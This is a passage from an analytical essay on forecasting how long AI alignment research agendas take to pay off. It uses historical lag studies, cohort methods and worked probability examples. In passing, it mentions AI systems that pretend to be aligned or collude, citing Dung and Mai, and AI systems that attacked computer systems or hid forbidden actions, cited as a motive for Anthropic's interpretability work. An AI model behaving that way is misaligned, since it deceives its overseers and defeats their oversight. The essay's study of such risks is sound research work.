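Five of the six agendas count as successes if the end point is a paper, two if it is adoption, and none if it is proof that the method prevents serious harm. Research can also be adopted without achieving its original aim. Anthropic uses interpretability tools in its audits, but its interpretability team no longer prioritizes the complete explanation it set out to find. Depending on the end point chosen, this table could be used to argue that alignment research pays off quickly or that it never has.

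The last column may stay empty for a long time, however good the methods are, because a disaster that a method prevents leaves no date in any record. To show that a method prevented a disaster, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without it, in conditions dangerous enough for the difference to matter. They do measure whether methods reduce bad behaviour in tests, but that is a fourth end point, which is easier to reach.

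The adoption column has enough events for a rough calculation. Counting each programme until its adoption, closure or the present, the six were open for about 35 years in total and two were adopted, a hazard of about 6% a year. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 21%, which is consistent with a mean wait of anywhere from five years to more than a century. The estimate is probably too high because these are famous programmes, and learning from human feedback would be on anyone's list because ChatGPT made it famous.

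### Failures that fed other work

Some of the unsuccessful lines of research were useful to other researchers, as the cancelled Navaho missile was to later weapons. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), thought that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency in the broader AI sphere". The employee has a stake in this claim, and it is hard to measure, but this kind of payoff would not appear in a record of adoptions.

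Sparse autoencoders may be a more concrete case. Anthropic's tool for describing a network's internal activity in words is also an autoencoder, trained to compress the activity and rebuild it. The main difference is that the compressed form is a written description instead of a list of features. Sparse autoencoders disappointed Google DeepMind's team on practical tasks, but the newer tool's explanations are still judged by how well the activity can be rebuilt from them.

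Agendas that are still open also contribute to each other. Irving and colleagues planned to save human time in debates by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as Christiano and colleagues had done with human preferences between video clips. Researchers were still publishing papers in 2025 on the idea that weaker supervisors might train stronger models, which the Superalignment team had studied in 2023 before it disbanded.

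Almost any line of research influences something, so counting every influence as a payoff would make nearly every agenda look successful. An analyst can still record influence by giving each use of the research its own entry. Agent foundations would then have one entry for its original aim, which is still open, and another for its influence on other researchers, with a date and a named example.

### The yearly lists as a cohort

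A proper cohort needs a list of agendas made before anyone knew how they would turn out. The "Shallow review", a yearly survey of technical AI safety research that began in 2023, comes closest. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers processed every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. They sorted about 800 links into agendas, and for many agendas recorded how the work is supposed to help, who does it, who funds it and what critics object to. Some entries include rough staff numbers, such as 10 to 50 full-time researchers on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and more than 500 on the iterative training that grew out of human feedback. The reviewers also try to track work that did not succeed, and they publish their data.

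Someone could fix an end point for each agenda in the 2023 edition and check every agenda each year, even if later editions no longer list it. An agenda may disappear from the list because its researchers gave up or renamed it, or because the reviewers overlooked it, and counting only the agendas that remain would bring back survivorship bias.

The 2023 edition of the list covered only "live agendas", so however carefully it was checked, it would leave out any that had already ended, including MIRI's engineering push. The agendas it included had been open for anywhere from a few months to ten years. An analyst should therefore count each one as at risk only from 2023, just as a conjecture should count only from the day it is added to a list of famous ones.

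Arb Research also acknowledges that its reviewers are not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry, and used only public information. They try to include early work that is hard to describe, but they say they mostly capture problems on which people can already write papers. The review therefore misses private work inside AI companies and much early theory. This work may well have different prospects from the published agendas, and the direction of the error is hard to guess because company work could reach use faster, as drugs with industry authors did in the medical cohort, while vague early theory probably fails more often.

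Arb Research also says its headings reflect what people happen to be doing, and it doesn't claim that they form a tidy classification. A paper on debate can appear under debate or under a heading for using AI to solve alignment. A cohort study would need stable definitions, because otherwise an agenda could appear to end when only its heading had changed.

The biggest obstacle is short follow-up. Suppose every agenda on the 2023 list will eventually pay off, with exponentially distributed lags averaging 10 years. About 26% would have paid off within three years. If only half ever pay off, with a mean lag of about four years, the three-year share would also be about 26%, and the shares at the end of each earlier year would differ by only about one agenda in a hundred. Nobody could tell from three years of data whether the field is slow or half its agendas will never pay off, and finding out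 will take many more years of follow-up.

Individual researchers sometimes keep better records than any list. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has published reviews of his own research for 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) wrote that he is working on the same threat as in 2019. He thinks that the human brain learns by a different and more powerful method than today's language models do, and that the main danger will come from AI that uses such a method. His agenda is still open after seven years, and it may have no observable payoff until somebody builds that kind of AI, however good the research is.

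### Tracing back in a field that grows quickly

Backward tracing will always find quick successes in a field like this, because most of its agendas are new. Suppose the true lags are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 years, and the number of agendas starting each year grows continuously at 30%. The payoff rate of 0.1 a year and the growth rate of 0.3 add up, as in the earlier examples of growth bias, so a tracer with perfect records would find a rate of 0.4 a year, or an average lag of 2.5 years. Only 2% of the traced lags would exceed ten years, compared with 37% of the true ones.

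The 30% is an assumption, but with growth this fast the traced average hardly depends on the true one:

| True mean lag | Average lag among successes traced back |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 30 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 years | 3.2 years |

Correcting for growth is therefore almost impossible to do reliably. An analyst who knew the growth rate and measured an average of 2.5 years would infer a true mean of 10 years, but a measurement of 3 years would imply a true mean of 30. If growth were actually 35% a year, the same 2.5 years would imply a true mean of 20. Alignment has only a handful of successes to average, and the lag for learning from human feedback changes by nine years depending on the start date chosen.

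Long lags are also missing because the field has not existed long enough to produce them. MIRI's work on agent foundations, the oldest of the six programmes, is 13 years old. Even if the field is dated from about 2003, when MIRI turned to alignment, nobody can observe a thirty-year lag before about 2033. Anyone looking for one today would have to start from work outside the field, such as the 1952 statistics behind the 2017 paper.

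## Using historical lags to judge alignment research

Alignment research is too young for anyone to have observed a thirty-year lag in it, so people who want to know whether an agenda can produce benefits in time use lag figures from older fields. The table compares eight studies that could provide those figures.

| Study | What put a line in the sample | Start and end dates | Limit on the record | Failed and unfinished lines | Effect on the answer |
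|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | Use in a chosen weapon | First idea and test, to the weapon's design | Nothing before 1945 | Missing | Shorter lag, no payoff fraction |
| TRACES | A link to one of five famous innovations | Earliest key event, to the innovation | None | Missing | Longer lag, no payoff fraction |
| Grant and colleagues on newborn care | A chain of citations from recent papers on five treatments | Typical year of the oldest papers, to that of the newest | Four generations of papers | Missing | The stopping rule sets the lag |
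| Balas and Boren | A successful trial and a recommendation | Research before the trial, to use in half of patients | Straight-line projection | Failures missing, unfinished lines projected to succeed | Late end point lengthens the lag, payoff fraction assumed to be 100% |
| 101 medical promises | A published promise, 1979–83 | The article, to a licence | 19 to 24 years of follow-up | Kept | Payoff fraction slightly low, typical lag unknown |
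| 32 famous treatments | A highly cited claim of success | First synthesis or patent, to the famous article | None | Only failures that first looked like successes | Old substances lengthen the lag |
| NIH grants | An award, 1980–2007 | The award, to a patent link | Patents up to 2012 | Kept | Weak end point raises the payoff fraction |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | Fame | Year posed, to year settled | Follow-up to 2020 | Unfinished lines kept, quick solutions missing | Longer lag |

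Hindsight's 1945 limit, lost records and the growth of science make lags look shorter than they were, while counting distant ancestors, using late end points and omitting quickly solved problems make them look longer. One study can contain both kinds of error. Among the 32 famous treatments, old substances raised the median lag, but growth in the number of new treatments would have lowered it. Nobody has measured either effect, so the 24-year median could be too high or too low.

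The payoff fraction, p, has no such balance. Only the studies of medical promises, grants and conjectures included lines of research that had not paid off. Anyone who takes a lag from one of the other five studies and ignores failure is in effect assuming that p is 100%.

### The argument from history

People who doubt that long-term alignment research can help in time can make a serious case from this record. Scientific ideas have usually taken more than ten years to reach routine use, and often more than twenty. An agenda that still needs new concepts is near the start of that process. Meanwhile, AI companies expect to automate their own research soon, and the leaders of one have given mid-2027 as the date, according to Arb Research. On this argument, ideas that start now will arrive too late, so funders should back methods that are nearly ready.

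Some alignment researchers add that money can't make up for lost time. They argue that each strong new researcher starts a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one, so having four times as many researchers doesn't cut the time to a quarter, though a good support team might double one person's speed. If every direction would succeed after exactly 30 years, adding a hundredth would not produce a solution any sooner. A related claim is that major new fields need 30 to 40 years to mature, because the founders win over the first generation of students and serious criticism has to wait for the next generation.

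The 30 to 40 years run from a field's founding to its maturity, and both dates are hard to fix. The people who give the figure don't list the fields and dates behind it, so nobody can check which fields they left out. They would probably not think of fields that never matured, or of fields that matured within ten years and now look like ordinary parts of another subject. In one version of the argument, alignment is 10 to 15 years old and needs another 25 to 35, but subtracting its age from 30 to 40 years leaves only 15 to 30.

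People can also use a field's results long before the field matures, so maturity is a late end point for measuring lags. Steam boilers had safety valves before physicists developed thermodynamics, and OpenAI used human feedback in its products less than five years after "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came out in 2017.

How much time adding researchers saves depends on the shortest possible lag. Suppose ten independent directions all succeed, with lags that average 30 years. If the lags are exponentially distributed, the first success comes after three years on average. If every direction instead needs at least 20 years, followed by an exponentially distributed wait averaging 10 more, the first success comes after 21 years on average. Pursuing ten directions rather than one therefore saves 27 years in the first case and nine in the second, although the average lag is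 the same.

Backward tracing is most reliable for short lags because it rarely misses quick successes. Medical X-rays had a lag of about a month and the video tape recorder had one of six years, so innovation does not always take several decades. These cases are weaker evidence about conceptual work, because the X-ray's lag is counted from Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery and leaves out the decades of experiments with electrical discharge tubes that made the discovery possible.

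Another way to use history is to count effort instead of years. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment with three other problems, using rough estimates from AI models.

| Problem | Period | Person-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe | About 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of the Apollo programme | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
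| P versus NP, still open | 1971 to 2026 | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety, still open | 2001 to 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than reaching the Moon, and gives a guess that 10 to 20% of the work is done. The comparison is better than most because it includes an unsolved problem. But boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years counted for steam-engine safety. Without them the total is roughly 2,600 to 9,500, which AI safety work may already have passed. Whether to count inspection as research therefore matters more than any error in the estimates for AI safety.

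Famous cases can also support optimism about long-term research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's team explained its change of plan, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that they expected to work within ten years. Newton also spent years on alchemy, and he could not have explained in advance how either that or his mechanics would change the world. A rule that protected his mechanics would have protected his alchemy too, so judging the rule requires knowing how many long shots turn out like his mechanics and how many like his alchemy.

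*Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it seems* cites Wilbur Wright, who thought heavier-than-air flight was fifty years away and helped build the first aircraft two years later. The essay argues that researchers' feeling that alignment is decades away is therefore consistent with a solution next year. The feeling is also consistent with a solution in 2100. Judging how much weight it deserves would require a list of problems that experts once thought were decades away, including those that are still unsolved.

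### From 18% to 1.6%

The 17-year figure for medicine shows what happens when somebody turns a historical lag into a forecast. Suppose that agendas have exponential lags with a median of 17 years and that every agenda eventually succeeds. The share that pay off within five years is

F(5) = 1 − 2^(−5/17) = 18%

A funder with 50 new agendas would expect about nine successes in five years and could be almost certain of at least one.

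Now suppose agendas fail as often as the 101 medical promises, of which five had produced a licence after about 20 years. With a median of 17 years, F(20) is 56%, so just over half of the eventual licences should have arrived by then. Dividing 5% by 56% gives a payoff fraction of about 9%, and multiplying that by the 18% gives a 1.6% chance that a new agenda pays off within five years. If the 50 agendas are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.016)^50, or about 56%. (It matches F(20) by coincidence.) The expected number of successes falls from nine to 0.8, and the chance of at least two is 20%.

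The median lag has little effect on this result. Once p has to match the promises, the five-year chance is 5/101 × F(5)/F(20), and a longer lag lowers both F(5) and F(20). The shape of the distribution matters much more. In the last row below, the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with age, as it might if every line of research needed years of preparation.

| Lags | Payoff fraction that fits the promises | Chance of payoff within 5 years | At least one of 50 |
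|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, median 8 years | 6% | 2.1% | 66% |
| Exponential, median 17 years | 9% | 1.6% | 56% |
| Exponential, median 30 years | 13% | 1.5% | 52% |
| Rising hazard, median 17 years | 8% | 0.5% | 21% |

For a five-year forecast, it is therefore more useful to know how many lines of research pay off in their first few years than whether lags in medicine average 17 or 30 years. The small number of licences also leaves a lot of uncertainty. With five successes among 101 promises, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Under the exponential with a 17-year median, that puts the chance of at least one success among 50 agendas anywhere from 24% to 85%.

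The calculation also breaks the rule that p and F must use the same dates, because neither 17-year figure runs from a published promise to a licence. Combining the two sources shows how much the missing failures matter, but 1.6% isn't an estimate for any real alignment agenda.

A drug licence also has no close equivalent in alignment. Licensing requires years of human trials, while an AI company can try a new training method in weeks, so medical lags may overestimate the lags in alignment research. But a licence means that a regulator has accepted evidence that the drug works. Alignment has no comparable test of whether a method prevents serious harm, and a developer's decision to adopt a method is much weaker evidence that it works.

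### Agendas that fail together

The 56% figure holds only if each agenda's success is independent of the others. If the 50 agendas instead form ten groups of five, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole, the chance of at least one success drops to 15%. If all 50 depend on one shared assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is 1.6%, the same as for a single agenda. The expected number of successes is 0.8 in every case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer possible futures, which should matter a great deal to a funder who needs only one working method.

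Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods already in use. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but once in ten when their failures are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai then checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as systems that pretend to be aligned or collude with each other. Learning from human feedback, learning from an AI model's feedback and using weaker supervisors to train stronger models shared five of the seven weaknesses. All three add a similar stage of training to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters a network's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, had more complementary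 weaknesses. But six of the seven could fail if models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai stress that their classification is exploratory, and it rests on their reasoning rather than on observed failures. It concerns whether a technique works, so it bears on p but not on how long an agenda takes. The timing of agendas can also be correlated. Any method that needed better language models would have become usable at about the same time as human feedback did.

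This changes how a funder should use the 1.6%. An agenda with a 1% chance of success and weaknesses that other agendas don't share may add more to the chance of at least one success than an agenda with a 2% chance that depends on the same assumption as forty others. Ranking agendas one at a time by their expected speed doesn't account for these shared assumptions.

### Choosing research by its expected lag

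Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, considers three scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that strategies which take a long time to pay off are worth most if automation comes late. Examples include outreach to students and support for politicians in junior offices, who may later reach more influential ones.

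Under the medical figures, a 17-year median lag and a 9% payoff fraction (p), an agenda that started in December 2026 would have a 0.4% chance of paying off by the end of 2027, 2.7% by the end of 2035 and 4.8% by the end of 2045. The roughly eightfold increase between 2027 and 2035 is a good reason to give weight to later scenarios when judging slow research. This ratio doesn't depend on p, which multiplies all three figures equally.

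Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people don't have to finish alignment research themselves. An incomplete agenda can still direct future AI researchers towards a promising problem, even if human researchers would have needed decades to make it practical. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. On this view, the lag ends when somebody understands an idea well enough to hand it over, rather than when there is a usable method, which makes it much shorter.

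In a comment beneath the post, Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines probably still cut the usefulness of such work by a factor of 10. With a 17-year median lag, about a tenth of the eventual payoffs would arrive within two and a half years, so his figure is reasonable for the very short timelines he had in mind. It is too severe for a deadline ten years away, when a third of the payoffs would have arrived. He also thought that a misguided agenda could do harm by passing bad ideas on to the AI researchers.

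The hand-over adds steps that can fail. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, pointed out that a company's leaders, or AI agents they trust, would have to choose to pursue the agenda. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, answered that researchers outside the companies could use models sold to the public instead. Lucas Teixeira doubted that outsiders could compete, because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research. If an agenda has a 50% chance each of being clear enough to hand over, finding someone willing to run it and being completed correctly, its chance of paying off is one in eight.

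No historical study of lags includes a hand-over of research to AI. The closest evidence is that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open mathematics problems, and it fully solved about 6% of them. Mathematics is an easier case because a computer can check a proof, while people have no equally reliable way to check a new theory of how an AI agent should reason. Even if AI solves a large share of open problems in mathematics, its rate of trusted solutions in alignment might therefore be much lower.

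When the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their plans, they chose work based on how long it would take to pay off. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic was that AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, the team needs an account of what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Anthropic's horizon of 6 to 18 months is a forecast for work that the team chose because it looks close to use. It leaves out the years of earlier interpretability research that the new tools build on, so comparing it with the lag of the original agenda would mean counting from two different starting points. The forecast can still be useful because the team stated it in advance. By June 2028 anyone could check which projects had helped with safety, provided the team also publishes the ones that hadn't.

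### Is a biased lag better than none?

Defenders of lag priors can reply that the alternative, somebody's intuition, may be worse. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency on how people learn from history, gives them some support. It describes how people tend to exaggerate the speed of past changes. Somebody may know when the great Roman estates were doomed, for example, without realising that they took two and a half centuries to disappear. The report also describes studies in which crude formulas predicted experts' decisions well. Counting the signs for and against a decision did about as well as a model with fitted weights.

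These formulas worked because researchers had already identified the factors that mattered. A prior for research lags that is based only on successes leaves out the fraction of research that pays off, which is a worse error than giving that fraction the wrong weight. Someone in 1983 who used the 17-year median to predict the fate of the 101 medical promises would have forecast 56 licences by 2002, but there were five. Someone with no data who guessed that one promise in ten would work would have come much closer. The same report warns that a biased look at the past may be worse than none.

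Lags traced back from successes have one sound use, which is to set an upper limit on the chance that a new line of research pays off within H years. Look-back windows, growth and lost records all remove slow cases more often than quick ones, so they make F(H), the share of successes that paid off within H years, too high. Leaving out failures amounts to setting p, the chance of ever paying off, at 100%, which cannot be too low. If start and payoff are dated the same way, the new line's chance should therefore be no higher than the traced F(H). Someone who claims a 60% chance within five years, in a field where only 20% of traced successes were that quick, has to explain what has changed.

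AI may be a good explanation, since it raised the hazard for mathematical conjectures in 2026 and could do the same for alignment. The ceiling also fails if the historical study started counting from a much earlier stage of research than the agenda does, as TRACES would for an agenda that begins with a working prototype.

Another defence is that a shared bias may cancel when comparing two agendas. The comparison is more reliable for which agenda is slower than for how much slower it is. With 30% annual growth, as in the alignment example, true average lags of 10 and 30 years become 2.5 and 3.0 years when traced back from successes. The slower agenda still looks slower, but the gap is so small that a handful of successes could easily reverse the order.

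Even when lags are measured correctly, the agenda with the shorter average lag can be less likely to pay off within a given time. Suppose lags are exponentially distributed, and 50% of the research lines in one agenda pay off after an average of 30 years, while 5% of those in another pay off after an average of 5 years. Tracing successes back to their origins would make the second agenda look up to six times as fast. But within five years, 7.7% of the lines in the first agenda will have paid off, compared with 3.2% in the second. The biases may also differ between agendas, since company work often stays private and academic theory is usually published.

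Reporting a range is a better defence, provided it varies the fraction of research that pays off as well as the lag. The British economists who valued cardiovascular research tried lags of 10, 17 and 25 years. If every line of research succeeds and lags follow an exponential distribution, medians of 10 and 25 years give 29% and 13% chances of a payoff within five years. Both are far above the 1.6% that takes failures into account, so a range of lags alone would give false confidence that the answer was between 13% and 29%.

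### A procedure for alignment agendas

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by choosing the sample and the end point before looking at the results.

1. Fix the end point and write down what would count as reaching it. "A developer used the method to train or check a model before releasing it" is an event with a date. "The method solved alignment" is not.
2. List research lines by start date, using a rule that anyone could have applied at the time, such as the first paper or grant. Count older lines as at risk only from the date of the list. Arb Research's yearly review could serve as the list.
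3. Keep every line, including the closed ones, and record why each closed. A line that ended because its method failed is a failure. If it only lost its funding, somebody else might revive it, so it should stay open with lower prospects.
4. Estimate p and F separately where the record is long enough, and always from the same pair of dates. Where it isn't, report the share that has paid off so far and borrow nothing from another field without saying so.
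5. Repeat the calculation with earlier and later start dates, and report each result.
6. Report bounds, and say which assumptions produce them. If the question is whether any agenda will succeed, include a case in which related agendas fail together.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst listed 40 research agendas at the end of 2023. By the end of 2026, developers had adopted three of them, seven had closed for good, and 30 were still open. The analyst wants to know what share developers will have adopted by the end of 2031.

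Without any assumptions about the future, the share of agendas adopted by 2031 must lie between 3 in 40 (8%) and 33 in 40 (83%). The analyst can narrow this range by estimating the yearly hazards of adoption and closure. If the ten agendas that left the cohort did so about halfway through, the 40 agendas were open for about 105 years in total, which gives hazards of 2.9% for adoption and 6.7% for closure. If both stay constant, about three more agendas will be adopted by 2031, for a total of 16%.

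The same data are also consistent with a very different pace. If AI researchers raised the adoption hazard tenfold and left the closure hazard unchanged, the total adopted would be 58%. If the three adopted agendas were the only ones close to use, it would stay at 8%. Reporting only the 16% would hide the most important assumption, that research will move as fast in the next five years as it did in the last three.

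Eight years without success is a weak reason to abandon an alignment agenda. If 9% of agendas eventually pay off, with a median lag of 17 years, a new agenda has a 1.6% chance of paying off in the next five years. One that has been open for eight years, as debate has, still has a 1.2% chance. Evidence about the method itself, such as a proof that a debate protocol fails or an experiment in which it works on hard questions, should change the estimate much more than the agenda's age does.
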